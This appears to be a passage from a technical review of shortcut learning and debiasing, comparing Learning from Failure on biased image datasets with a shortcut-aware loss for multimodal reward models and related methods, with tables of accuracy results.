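Nam and colleagues used the ratio from the shortcut-aware loss to train image classifiers five years before Li and colleagues applied it to reward models. In most of the image experiments, they planted the bias themselves, so they knew how many training images followed it. Other researchers later repeated the tests with weaker biases and with none, which shows how the ratio behaves when a dataset's degree of bias is unknown.

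### The same formula with a different proxy

Nam and colleagues called their method Learning from Failure and its weight the relative difficulty score. The score is the proxy's share of the two losses, as in the SFC. The losses also match, because image classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which for a choice between two answers is the Bradley-Terry loss. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label.

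Li and colleagues do not cite Learning from Failure. They cite only one paper by Nam, a later one about a different method, when discussing worst-group accuracy.

Nam and colleagues' proxy receives the whole image, as the main model does, while Li and colleagues' proxy receives only text. A special training loss makes Nam and colleagues' proxy biased, so a developer can use their method without knowing what the shortcut is. However, the method relies on an assumption about which patterns a network learns first.

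### Which biases do harm

Nam and colleagues based that assumption on two datasets. In Colored MNIST, nearly all images of a given handwritten digit have the same colour. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, nearly all images of a given kind of object have the same type of damage, such as fog, snow or pixelation. In the test images, colour and damage are unrelated to the label.

When 99% of the training images followed the planted link between colour and digit, a network trained to recognise digits scored 50.34% on the test, compared with 96.41% after training on unbiased data. Nam and colleagues then reversed the task and trained a network to name the colour, with the digit as the potential shortcut. The correlation was just as strong, but the network scored 99.97%, compared with 100% after training on unbiased data. The pattern was the same on Corrupted CIFAR-10, where bias reduced accuracy from 80.00%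 to 22.72% when the task was to recognise the object, but only from 99.62% to 98.34% when it was to recognise the type of corruption. They concluded that a bias does harm only if it is easier to learn than the task.

When the bias was the easier pattern, the training loss on images that followed it quickly dropped to almost zero, while the loss on images that conflicted with it rose before falling. When the bias was the harder pattern, the two losses were almost indistinguishable. An image's loss early in training is therefore a clue to whether it conflicts with a harmful bias.

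### Keeping the proxy biased

The clue disappears if the proxy goes on to learn the bias-conflicting images too. To prevent this, Nam and colleagues trained the proxy with generalised cross-entropy, a loss that other researchers had designed for data with wrong labels:

loss = (1 - p^q) / q,

where p is the probability that the proxy gives to the correct label and q is a number between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. For larger q, its gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by p^q. Nam and colleagues set q to 0.7, so the factor is 0.93 for an image to which the proxy gives a probability of 90%, and 0.04 for one to which it gives 1%. Images that the proxy gets badly wrong hardly affect it, and whatever it learns first becomes stronger. Focal loss does the reverse.

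On Colored MNIST, the resulting proxy correctly classified all the images that followed the bias and did little better than chance on those that conflicted with it. An ordinary network got about half of the conflicting images right, so it had partly learned the digits.

Most of the improvement depended on the proxy's special loss. With 99% of images following the bias, Learning from Failure scored 74.01% on Colored MNIST. When Nam and colleagues trained the proxy with ordinary cross-entropy instead, the score fell to 49.90%, slightly below the 50.34% reached without weighting. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the scores were 41.37% with the special loss, 25.15% with ordinary cross-entropy and 22.72% without weighting. With ordinary cross-entropy, the two models have the same input and similar losses, so their predictions are similar and the ratio stays close to 1/2.

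Li and colleagues train their proxy with the ordinary loss. Because they make only a single pass over the data, the proxy has little chance to memorise bias-conflicting pairs. In longer training it could memorise them from the text alone, and generalised cross-entropy might then be useful.

### Results with planted biases

The table shows accuracy on unbiased test images, averaged over three runs.

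| Training images that follow the bias | Colored MNIST, ordinary | Colored MNIST, Learning from Failure | Corrupted CIFAR-10, ordinary | Corrupted CIFAR-10, Learning from Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77.63 | 85.39 | 45.24 | 59.95 |
| 98% | 62.29 | 80.48 | 30.21 | 49.43 |
| 99% | 50.34 | 74.01 | 22.72 | 41.37 |
| 99.5% | 35.34 | 63.39 | 17.93 | 31.66 |

When 99.5% of the Colored MNIST training images follow the bias, only about 300 of the 60,000 conflict with it. Learning from Failure still scored higher at this ratio than group distributionally robust optimisation, which used colour labels and reached 59.67%. But on Colored MNIST at 99%, Learning from Failure closed only about half the gap to training on unbiased data, and on Corrupted CIFAR-10 it closed about a third.

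Nam and colleagues also kept the biased proxy but replaced the weights with RUBi's mask, which changes the main model's predictions during training. The mask scored 52.41% on Colored MNIST at 99%, barely above ordinary training. They concluded that weighting generally works better than changing predictions, but they tested only this mask, and products of experts outperformed it in the language experiments.

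### Real photographs and X-rays

Nam and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where it is correlated with gender. Accuracy, averaged equally over the combinations of hair colour and gender, rose from 70.25% to 84.24%. For heavy make-up, which is also correlated with gender, accuracy rose only from 62.00% to 66.20%.

They also collected a dataset, Biased Action Recognition (BAR), with 1,941 training photographs of six actions in their typical places, such as climbing on a rock wall. The 654 test photographs show the same actions elsewhere, for example climbing on ice. Reweighting raised accuracy on the test photographs from 51.85% to 62.98%.

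Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested Learning from Failure on chest X-rays in *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification*. In one training set, most scans with pneumonia came from one collection and most healthy scans from another, while about a tenth had the reverse pairing. They measured AUC, the chance that a model scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training gave 96.5% on scans that followed the pattern and 31.2% on scans that conflicted with it. Learning from Failure gave 68.6% on the first group and 87.5% on the second. It raised the average of the two from 63.9% to 78.0%, and AUC on scans from a third source from 71.6% to 87.7%.

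In two other training sets, gender was correlated with collapsed lung. About nine tenths of the scans again followed the pattern, but ordinary training already averaged 83.3% and 82.8%, and Learning from Failure made almost no difference (83.1% and 83.2%). The proportion of examples that follow a pattern is therefore a poor guide to how much harm the pattern does, as the reversed task on Colored MNIST had suggested.

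### Stabilising the ratio

To keep training stable, Nam and colleagues replaced each image's current loss in the ratio with a running average over its earlier losses. Vandenhirtz and colleagues report a second adjustment, which divides each model's loss on an image by that model's largest loss on any image with the same label.

This normalisation can change a weight considerably. Suppose the proxy's loss on an image is 3.0 and the main model's is 0.69, so the raw ratio is 0.81. If the largest losses for that label are 6.0 for the proxy and 1.5 for the main model, the normalised losses are 0.50 and 0.46, and the weight falls to 0.52. Vandenhirtz and colleagues object that such adjustments distort the weights.

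An advantage of normalisation is that it can stop the correction from weakening as the main model's loss falls. In the earlier example of 95 pairs that follow a text pattern and five that don't, the 95 pairs' share of the total weight rose to 87% with the raw ratio. If the proxy's largest loss for each label is its loss on the five pairs, and the main model's loss is the same on all 100, normalisation keeps that share at 39% however low the main model's loss becomes.

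Li and colleagues describe neither adjustment. A running average would not help in their procedure, because each pair appears only once, but they could have normalised the losses.

### The ratio against a power of 1 - p

Vandenhirtz and colleagues proposed the weight (1 - p)^0.7, which needs no stabilising and takes p from the biased proxy. They used it in a larger system with an autoencoder that reconstructs the image to help users identify the bias. To compare the weights directly, they also trained this system with the ratio instead. The table gives accuracy on unbiased Colored MNIST test images.

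| Bias-conflicting training images | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Autoencoder system, ratio | Autoencoder system, (1 - p)^0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.92 | 70.18 | 80.15 | 85.24 |
| 10% | 91.24 | 81.99 | 86.13 | 85.35 |
| 5% | 85.48 | 81.18 | 84.10 | 86.14 |
| 2% | 73.28 | 76.97 | 79.38 | 83.80 |
| 1% | 59.41 | 68.91 | 74.22 | 80.03 |
| 0.5% | 43.70 | 60.42 | 64.17 | 71.63 |

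The power of 1 - p had the higher average in five of these six comparisons and in all six on Corrupted CIFAR-10, and it usually varied less between runs. But the autoencoder seems to lower accuracy on harder images. With 0.5% bias-conflicting images in Corrupted CIFAR-10, the system scored 27.30% with the new weight, while Learning from Failure without the autoencoder scored 30.04%.

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective*, tried capped weights of 1/p, which are balancing weights when labels are equally common. Their proxy also used generalised cross-entropy. With 0.5% bias-conflicting images, the capped weights scored 95.57% on Colored MNIST against 93.38% for Learning from Failure, and 45.76% against 41.95% on Corrupted CIFAR-10. With 1% on Corrupted CIFAR-10, Learning from Failure's ratio did better, scoring 53.36% against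 51.64%. Scores are only comparable within one study, because ordinary training reached 80.18% on their most biased version of Colored MNIST but 35.34% on Nam and colleagues' version.

### When the bias is weak or absent

With 20% bias-conflicting images, ordinary training beat Learning from Failure by almost 25 points. The method's accuracy fell from 81.99% at 10% to 70.18% at 20%, even though the data was less biased. Vandenhirtz and colleagues suggest that the bias was probably no longer easier to learn than the digits. They also failed to reproduce Nam and colleagues' gain at 5%, perhaps because they generated a new dataset for each run.

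Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, studied this problem in more detail. They argue that standard benchmarks are unrealistic because every image has a feature that strongly predicts a label. In real data, such features may be rare or only weakly predictive. Only about 8% of the examples they analysed from COCO, a large photograph collection, had a biased feature, even by a lenient definition. They tested the ratio on versions of Colored MNIST with different kinds of bias:

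| Bias in the training data | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Learning from Failure with shuffled proxy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, in every image | 53.4 | 64.6 | 68.0 |
| Strong, in few images | 89.8 | 63.3 | 89.1 |
| Weak | 91.7 | 69.7 | 91.1 |
| None | 94.1 | 70.2 | 93.2 |

Kuang and colleagues trace the drops in performance to images without a biased feature. When most images are of this kind, the proxy learns the real task from them, and its loss on them becomes small. They then get low weights, although they are the best examples for learning the task. The main model trains mostly on the images the proxy got wrong, which in an unbiased dataset are unusual or badly written digits.

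To fix this, they make the real task unlearnable for the proxy by cutting its training images into patches and shuffling them, which destroys shapes but keeps colours. This recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy on Colored MNIST. On unbiased Corrupted CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy only from 52.0% to 57.3%, still far below the 67.9% that ordinary training reached.

*Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022) instead trained the proxy on a subset of the data in which the bias is stronger. In Kuang and colleagues' tests, this variant scored 84.1% on unbiased Colored MNIST, better than the original method but ten points below ordinary training.

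In *Diffusing DeBias*, Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025) trained the proxy only on synthetic images. They made these images with a generator trained on the biased data, and it mostly reproduced the typical combinations, such as waterbirds on water. They then froze the proxy and trained the main model on the real images, weighting each one by the same ratio. Because the proxy never trained on the real bias-conflicting images, it could not memorise them.

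On Waterbirds, the method reached 91.56% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 78.00% for Learning from Failure and 62.60% for ordinary training. On BAR, it reached 72.81%, compared with the 62.98% that Nam and colleagues had published. On CIFAR-10 with no planted bias, it scored 83.87% and ordinary training scored 83.26%, so the ratio need not harm a model trained on unbiased data if the proxy is suitable. The drawback is that the method needs an image generator, which took about 14 hours to train on the largest dataset tested.

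### What this implies for preference data

Removing the image from a reward model's proxy resembles Kuang and colleagues' shuffling. The proxy can't learn to check answers against the image, but it can still learn part of the real task from the text. For example, it can learn that an answer that ignores the question is bad whatever the image shows. Pairs containing such answers may then get low weights even though no shortcut is involved.

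If the text contains no information about the preference, the proxy's average loss can't fall below 0.69. If its loss is 0.69 on every pair, the SFC depends only on the main model. It is 0.93 for a pair that the main model ranks correctly with a margin of 3, and 0.35 for one that it ranks wrongly with a margin of -1. The wrongly ranked pair still has about six times as much influence on the main model as the other, compared with fifteen times under the ordinary loss. The main model would probably learn more slowly from its mistakes, which is a milder problem than the one on unbiased images, where the proxy had learned the task itself.

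Li and colleagues did not test this case. On all three of their datasets, a text-only model predicted at least 85% of the held-out preferences. A developer with a new dataset can measure this accuracy before deciding whether to use the weights, but cannot tell from a high figure how much of it comes from shortcuts rather than legitimate judgements about the text.

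## Transfer tests on multimodal reward models

Researchers usually knew which bias they had planted in the image experiments, but nobody has a record of the biases in real preference data, so Li and colleagues looked for shortcuts by testing how well reward models transferred between datasets. They trained each model on a single dataset, once with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and once with the shortcut-aware loss, and tested it on that dataset and two others.

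### Three preference datasets

All three datasets focus on tasks such as answering questions about pictures and writing captions, but the preferred answers come from different procedures.

| Dataset | Training queries | Test queries | Answers per query | How the preference arose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 79,258 | 1,000 | 4 | GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, judged the answers |
| POVID | 16,336 | 400 | 2 | A standard answer beats a version with inserted hallucinations |
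| RLHF-V | 5,265 | 400 | 2 | A person's correction beats the model's original answer |

No picture appears in both the training and test parts of a dataset. Li and colleagues assume that all three datasets favour the same qualities, faithfulness and helpfulness, so a model that learned to judge these from one dataset should stay accurate on the other two. The assumption holds only roughly. In the third dataset, GPT-4V compared whole answers, while the two answers in POVID or RLHF-V differ mainly in errors that were inserted or corrected, so even a model without shortcuts could lose some accuracy when tested on a different dataset.

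Training uses the setup described earlier, with InternVL2-8B, one pass through the data and a frozen vision encoder. Training can therefore change how the model uses visual features but not the features themselves, while the language model can adapt freely to patterns in the text.

### Accuracy with and without images

With the ordinary loss, the models reached these accuracies, where guessing would give 50%:

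| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

Average accuracy was 91.4% on the three in-distribution tests and 68.1% on the six out-of-distribution tests. The model trained on POVID ranked every held-out POVID pair correctly but only about 191 of the 400 RLHF-V pairs. Li and colleagues call the RLHF-V result worse than random, though random guessing would score that low about one time in five.

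They then removed the images from training, testing or both, and measured in-distribution accuracy again:

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 | |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 | 1.2 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 | 1.4 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 | 2.8 |

The models trained with images still ranked 88.5% of the pairs correctly when the images were removed, so they had learned rules that work on text alone. A developer who tested only on held-out data from the same source would hardly notice if the images were missing.

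*BaseReward* found that text-only preference data improve multimodal reward models, so some of what these models learn from text must be useful for judging answers about pictures rather than a shortcut. But the text-only models in Li and colleagues' study did poorly on the datasets they had not trained on, which suggests that much of their accuracy came from patterns specific to one dataset.

Vision-language models that write a verdict instead of giving a score also seem to depend very little on the image. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, hid the images from six such judges. Accuracy fell by at most 2.9 points on MLLM-as-a-Judge and 4.0 points on VL-RewardBench, and two judges did slightly better on MLLM-as-a-Judge without images. The judges were only 45% to 67% accurate with images, so their accuracy had less room to fall than that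 of Li and colleagues' reward models.

### Shortcut-Failure Degradation

Li and colleagues defined Shortcut-Failure Degradation (SFD) to measure how far text shortcuts account for the failures. They trained a text-only proxy on the same dataset as the reward model, starting from the same parameters, and used it to rank the pairs in an out-of-distribution test set. SFD is the reward model's accuracy on the pairs the proxy ranks correctly, minus its accuracy on the rest. Gururangan and colleagues had split the SNLI test set in much the same way.

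With ordinary training, SFD averaged 39.5 points over the six tests and ranged from 14.2 to 57.5. If the proxy were right on 60% of the pairs, a reward model with 68.1% overall accuracy and an SFD of 39.5 would get 84% of those pairs right and 44% of the rest.

Difficulty alone can also produce a positive SFD. For example, half the pairs in a test set might be easy, so that any model gets 95% of them right, and half hard, so that any model gets 55% right. If the proxy and the reward model share no shortcut and their mistakes are independent given the difficulty, the pairs that the proxy gets wrong are still mostly hard ones. The reward model then scores 80% where the proxy is right and 59% where it is wrong, an SFD of 21 points. Mislabelled pairs have a similar effect, because competent models tend to disagree with the recorded label together.

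The average of 39.5 is well above this invented figure, so difficulty probably doesn't explain all of it. A useful control would split each test set with a text-only model trained on a different dataset. The same pairs would be hard for that model, but it would have learned different shortcuts.

Zou and colleagues provide some evidence that judges fail on pairs they can solve. They had GPT-4o decide, without the image, which answer in each pair was more informative, meaning that it went further beyond a minimal reply. As a judge on MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3% of the pairs where people preferred the more informative answer and on 26.3% of the others. The judges often answered the original questions correctly when asked directly, even though they had chosen the wrong answer when comparing the two. Removing the image reduced accuracy more on the pairs where informativeness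 was misleading, as one would expect if the image matters most when the text favors the wrong answer.

### Where the shortcuts come from

The irrelevant details in POVID's rejected answers help explain how a text-only model could rank 99.5% of the pairs correctly. In RLHF-V, such details are probably much less useful for spotting the rejected answer, because people corrected mistakes a model made on its own.

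Answer length could also explain part of the POVID model's failure on RLHF-V. The preferred answer is the longer one in 31.5% of POVID's training pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback's and 67.8% of RLHF-V's. A rule that favours the shorter answer would thus be right on up to 68.5% of POVID's pairs but only about 32% of RLHF-V's. In Li and colleagues' length-balanced check, text-only models lost little accuracy, so the text must contain other usable patterns. The check used only in-distribution data, however, and does not rule out that the POVID model also learned to prefer short answers.

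Matching the answers' lengths did not remove the preference for informative answers either. In Zou and colleagues' tests on four judges, the accuracy gap between the two kinds of pair shrank but was still 26.0 to 45.5 points.

The amount of training data made little difference. Li and colleagues cut VLFeedback's 79,000 training queries to 5,000 and 3,000, and average accuracy on the other two datasets was 78.4% and 78.8%, compared with 79.3% for the full set. The models trained on POVID and RLHF-V averaged 53.9% and 71.3% on the datasets they had not seen. VLFeedback has four answers per query, so 3,000 queries can supply up to 18,000 pairs, more than RLHF-V contains. Even so, the full set has 26 times as many queries as the smallest subset and scored only half a point higher, so size does not explain why VLFeedback transfers better.

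Li and colleagues also argue that text patterns are easier to learn than visual ones because a picture contains far more detail than a short answer. They tested this by varying the maximum number of sub-images per picture, since more sub-images give the model finer detail. As the limit rose, in-distribution accuracy stayed about the same. On unfamiliar data, accuracy generally rose and SFD fell, except for the models trained on VLFeedback. Raising the limit from 6 to 12 hardly reduced SFD further, so finer detail helps only to a limited extent.

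### Results with the shortcut-aware loss

The shortcut-aware loss raised average out-of-distribution accuracy from 68.1% to 78.5%, while in-distribution accuracy fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. SFD dropped in all six transfer tests.

On 400 test pairs, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 2.3 points, and averaging over six tests reduces it to around one point. The choice of test pairs therefore can't explain a gain of 10.4 points, but it could easily explain an in-distribution loss of 1.2. The results may also vary between training runs, but Li and colleagues don't report the spread over random seeds. In the HANS experiments, accuracy on unfamiliar data often varied by several points from run to run.

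The gains at other model sizes make it less likely that the improvement came from a lucky run. The average out-of-distribution gain was 6.4 points with the two-billion-parameter InternVL2, 6.8 with the four-billion version and 10.4 with the eight-billion version. Larger models were better overall with ordinary training too, but at every size the model trained on POVID did poorly on RLHF-V.

The drop in SFD is weaker evidence that the models came to rely less on text, because a general improvement of the size Li and colleagues found would lower SFD anyway. In the invented test set, if the reward model's success rate on hard pairs rises from 55% to 75% for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, its overall accuracy rises from 75% to 85% and SFD falls from 21 points to 11.

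The gain is also modest compared with the effect of changing the training data. With ordinary training, replacing POVID with 3,000 VLFeedback queries raises average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 53.9% to 78.8%, although the two averages come from different pairs of test sets. Developers who can choose their training data may therefore gain more from that choice than from reweighting samples.

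### Choosing among 64 answers

Li and colleagues repeated their best-of-64 test with the shortcut-aware reward models, and GPT-4o graded the selected answers. MM-Vet covers abilities such as recognising objects and reading text, LLaVA-Bench covers helpfulness and complex reasoning, and MMHal-V measures how well answers avoid hallucinations.

| Training data and loss | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
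|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, ordinary | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, shortcut-aware | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, ordinary | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, shortcut-aware | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, ordinary | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, shortcut-aware | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

Selection with an ordinary reward model made the answers worse in three of the nine cases: POVID on LLaVA-Bench, and RLHF-V on both MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench. Selection with a shortcut-aware model improved the answers in all nine, though by only half a point for POVID on LLaVA-Bench. The shortcut-aware models outperformed their ordinary counterparts in every case, by 0.6 to 6.5 points on MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench and by 0.04 to 0.28 on MMHal-V.

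For smaller numbers of candidates, Li and colleagues averaged the result over all subsets of the 64, which gives a steadier estimate than a single draw. They report that the shortcut-aware models made better use of additional candidates and were less prone to overoptimisation, where adding candidates eventually makes the chosen answer worse.

The nine comparisons are not independent, because they involve only three pairs of trained models and all the models choose from candidates written by the same generator. Using GPT-4o as the judge is another weakness. Zou and colleagues found in pairwise comparisons that it prefers informative answers, and this preference could also affect its grades here. A reference answer would make the grades less dependent on GPT-4o's own judgment.

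### Does benchmark accuracy predict better selection?

Transfer accuracy does not reliably predict which reward model will select the best answers. With ordinary training, the POVID model was the least accurate on unfamiliar datasets (53.9%) but raised the MM-Vet score by 3.3 points when used to select answers. The RLHF-V model was more accurate (71.3%) but lowered the score. The VLFeedback model did best on both measures.

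Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, studied this question with reward models that take very little compute to train. They attached a small linear scorer to an intermediate layer of a frozen vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, and trained it to score a caption from the web higher than an altered copy. A typical alteration changes a red fence to a blue one and nothing else. Changing a single word keeps the author, style and length the same, whereas the details POVID inserts, which are also artificial errors, make the rejected answer recognisable by its wording.

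The scorers then chose among 16 candidates in captioning and question-answering tests drawn from 2,500 prompts. Benchmark accuracy did not predict how much a scorer improved the selected answers. On a set of hard questions, a scorer built on the two-billion-parameter model beat one built on the eight-billion-parameter model by 3.6 points, although the larger one scored higher on VL-RewardBench.

Two scorers can also have nearly the same benchmark accuracy but different strengths. Li, Fan and colleagues ranked the altered captions by how much the change affected CLIP, a model that matches images to text, and trained one scorer on each end of the ranking. The scorers reached 59.7% and 60.3% accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench, excluding its safety category, which mostly reflected length. On VL-RewardBench, one scored 72.0% at judging hallucinations and 63.4% at reasoning, while the other scored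 78.4% and 56.8%.

In another experiment, caption selection improved but benchmark accuracy fell. A new scorer was trained on 3,462 pairs built from the generator's own candidate captions, which automatic checks had labelled right or wrong. The captions it selected were 5.1 percentage points less likely to name an object absent from the picture than the generator's default captions. Its accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 61.5%, below the 66.9% and 68.2% of the scorers trained on altered captions. The same measure of absent objects was used to label the caption pairs and grade the final captions, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of error.

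Li, Fan and colleagues also cite a contrary earlier result. Among judges that write out their verdicts, accuracy on VL-RewardBench correlated above 0.9 with accuracy in best-of-N selection on MMMU-Pro, a test of difficult questions with images. Those judges may have differed widely in general ability, which would make the two accuracies rise and fall together. For models that output a score, benchmark accuracy is a poor substitute for testing selection on the candidates the model will rank. The best-of-64 results are therefore stronger evidence for the shortcut-aware loss than the transfer accuracies are.

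### Missing comparisons and later work

Li and colleagues compare the shortcut-aware loss only with ordinary training. Their results support weighting with a text-only proxy on these datasets, but not their choice of ratio. Testing debiased focal loss and a product of experts with the same proxy would show whether the ratio has an advantage. Learning from Failure already uses the ratio, so a comparison with it would isolate the effect of hiding the image from the proxy.

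Some simpler controls are also missing. A developer could shuffle the weights among the pairs in each batch, which would keep the distribution of weights but break the link between each pair's weight and its text. If accuracy on unfamiliar data still rose, the gain would come from something other than giving the right pairs more weight. Stopping ordinary training earlier would test whether a looser fit to the data is enough to produce the gain.

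These controls matter most for POVID, where the text predicts nearly every label. As calculated earlier, weights can't separate text from label when the training data contain almost no counterexamples. Yet the models trained on POVID probably improved. Scores on the six transfer tests rose by about 62 points in total. On the four tests that did not involve a POVID-trained model, ordinary models scored a total of 73 points below models trained on the test's own dataset. If the POVID-trained models had gained nothing, those four tests would have had to account for the whole rise, closing about 85% of that gap. The improved selection scores for POVID also suggest a gain. The weights may have slowed the learning of the text pattern during the short training run, but Li and colleagues do not provide the measurements needed to check this.

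The two later papers that deal most directly with text bias in multimodal reward models and judges do not rerun the method. Zou and colleagues call it the work closest to theirs, but they propose changing how judges work without further training. Their judge corrects both answers against the image, merges the corrections into one reference text, and compares the original answers with that text. With this procedure, GPT-4o's accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge rose from 66.5% to 75.8%. On pairs where the more informative answer was wrong, accuracy rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, which is still below chance.

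*DT2IT-MRM* changes the data instead. For each query, one randomly chosen model writes all the candidate answers, so preferred and rejected answers usually share a style. If all the candidates are good, the same model answers again with a noisy version of the image, which produces realistic mistakes in the model's own wording. Its reward model averages 80.5% on three benchmarks, compared with 75.2% for BaseReward, and uses about 35% as much data. The recipe also relabels existing datasets, including POVID and VLFeedback, and retrains the model repeatedly, so the gain cannot be attributed to matching styles alone. Its comparisons do not include the shortcut-aware loss.

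### Hiding the prompt instead of the image

Text reward models can ignore the prompt the way multimodal ones ignore the image. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, used an existing reward model to score pairs of responses after replacing their prompt with others from the same dataset. The differences between the paired scores still centred on their original values. Such a model can fit its training data but may prefer the same response even when a different prompt calls for the other one.

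Mao and colleagues split the score difference between two responses into a prompt-free part and a prompt-related part. The prompt-free part answers the question of which response the model would prefer if the prompt were unknown. Write d(x) for the score difference under prompt x. The prompt-free part is the number c for which

average over x of 1 / (1 + e^(-(d(x) - c))) = 1/2.

Once c is subtracted, the model favours neither response on average across prompts. For example, if three equally likely prompts give differences of 3, 1 and -1, then c is 1, because subtracting 1 gives probabilities of 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12, which average 0.50. For the prompt with a difference of 3, the prompt-related part is 2.

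Mao and colleagues derive this rule by requiring that the prompt-related preference share no information with the prompt-free one, while keeping as much information of its own as possible. In practice, they draw prompts from the dataset and weight each one by how likely it is to have produced the two responses, a form of importance weighting. A binary search then finds c. The method needs extra scoring under other prompts but no second reward model.

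Training gives priority to pairs with a small prompt-free part, measured as the preferred response's advantage over the rejected one:

1. Compute the prompt-free part for every pair in the batch.
2. Divide the values into a low and a high cluster, and average the boundary with those of earlier batches to obtain a threshold.
3. Train on the pairs below the threshold, and return the others to the pool for a limited number of later attempts.

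Mao and colleagues prioritize pairs for which the reward model would prefer the wrong response without the prompt. The shortcut-aware loss also often gives such pairs a high weight, but it uses a separate proxy to judge them. Mao and colleagues measure the bias in the reward model itself, so a deferred pair can return once the bias has weakened. *DynaCF* (2026) also aims to diagnose shortcuts in the reward model during training, using counterfactuals.

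The first test of the method used data with a built-in length bias, where the preferred response was longer in 80% of the pairs. On RewardBench, a benchmark of text preference pairs, a one-billion-parameter reward model averaged 50.6% after ordinary training and 55.8% after training with prioritised pairs.

A second test added copies of half the training pairs, with the preference reversed and a sentence added to the prompt asking for the longest or shortest possible response. These copies are consistent with the originals only if the model takes the prompt into account. Average accuracy was 46.4% with ordinary training, 51.6% with prioritised pairs and 52.0% with the original pairs alone. The method therefore recovered most of the lost accuracy, but mainly by favouring the original pairs rather than by learning anything useful from the reversed ones.

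They also used ordinary preference data to compare the method with RRM, which adds constructed prompt-response pairs to the training data. The table gives averages over three seeds. AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-adjusted win rates. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on pairs that the reward model has selected.

| Test | Ordinary training | RRM | Prioritised pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
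| RewardBench, Llama-3-8B | 72 | 77 | 82 |
| RewardBench, Mistral-7B | 66 | 70 | 75 |
| AlpacaEval 2, best of 4 | 33.2 | 35.3 | 38.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2, best of 32 | 35.8 | 41.1 | 44.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, after DPO | 30.5 | 39.5 | 40.6 |
| MT-Bench, second turn, after DPO | 6.51 | 7.46 | 8.03 |

The method beats ordinary training by a large margin in every row. It also beats the rival method, though only narrowly after DPO on AlpacaEval 2. These experiments include repeated runs and a comparison with a competing method, both of which Li and colleagues' study lacks. They support the general strategy of training more on pairs where partial input misleads, but the method selects pairs outright, and the experiments do not test the SFC or any other ratio of losses.

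The split is an approximation. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the two parts may not add up neatly in every model, so they use the prompt-free part only to choose training pairs, not to correct the final scores. A large prompt-free part is also sometimes justified, since a response full of errors is worse than a correct one under almost any prompt. Postponing such pairs can deprive the model of useful training signal.

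## Audits of debiased models and of current multimodal models

Higher accuracy on shifted test data is only indirect evidence that a model relies less on a shortcut, because other changes can also raise accuracy. Researchers who examined the gains on VQA-CP found that much of the improvement did not come from better use of the image. In tests, newer multimodal models still rely on shortcuts, but how much they do so depends heavily on the task.

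### Gains from reversing the training answers

VQA-CP separates training and test questions by their answers. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, pointed out that, as a result, answers that are common in training for a given type of question tend to be rare in the test, and vice versa. A method can therefore score well by favouring rare training answers, without using the picture.

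A program that reads only the first few words of the question shows how well inverting the training answer frequencies can work. It counts how often each answer occurs in training for that type of question, then draws an answer at random with probability inversely proportional to the count. If 90% of the training answers are "yes" and 10% are "no", it answers "no" 90% of the time. It scored 83.25% on yes/no questions and 49.30% on number questions, higher than any published method in the comparison. It scored 0.02% on all other questions, which have too many possible answers for random guessing to work.

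Two common practices hid the problem. Almost all research groups chose their settings on the test set, which favours settings that reverse the training answers even if nobody intends it. They also usually measured ordinary accuracy by training a second copy of the model on VQA v2, where the answers are more balanced, so there is less to reverse.

Teney and colleagues measured the effect with a simple penalty. They paired each question with a random image and trained the model to give the correct answer a low probability for that pair. They also held back 8,000 VQA-CP training questions to test the same model on data similar to its training data.

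| Penalty weight | VQA-CP v2 test, all | Yes/no | Other | Held-back training questions | VQA v2, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.82 | 42.98 | 43.95 | 64.73 | 59.93 |
| 5 | 51.15 | 75.06 | 45.99 | 59.28 | 59.22 |
| 12 | 55.37 | 83.89 | 44.20 | 54.24 | 57.24 |

At a weight of 12, accuracy fell by 10.5 points on familiar data but by only 2.7 points in the usual check on VQA v2. Teney and colleagues recommend judging methods by the "other" questions, where guessing doesn't help. The two-point gain on those questions at a weight of 5 may be a real improvement.

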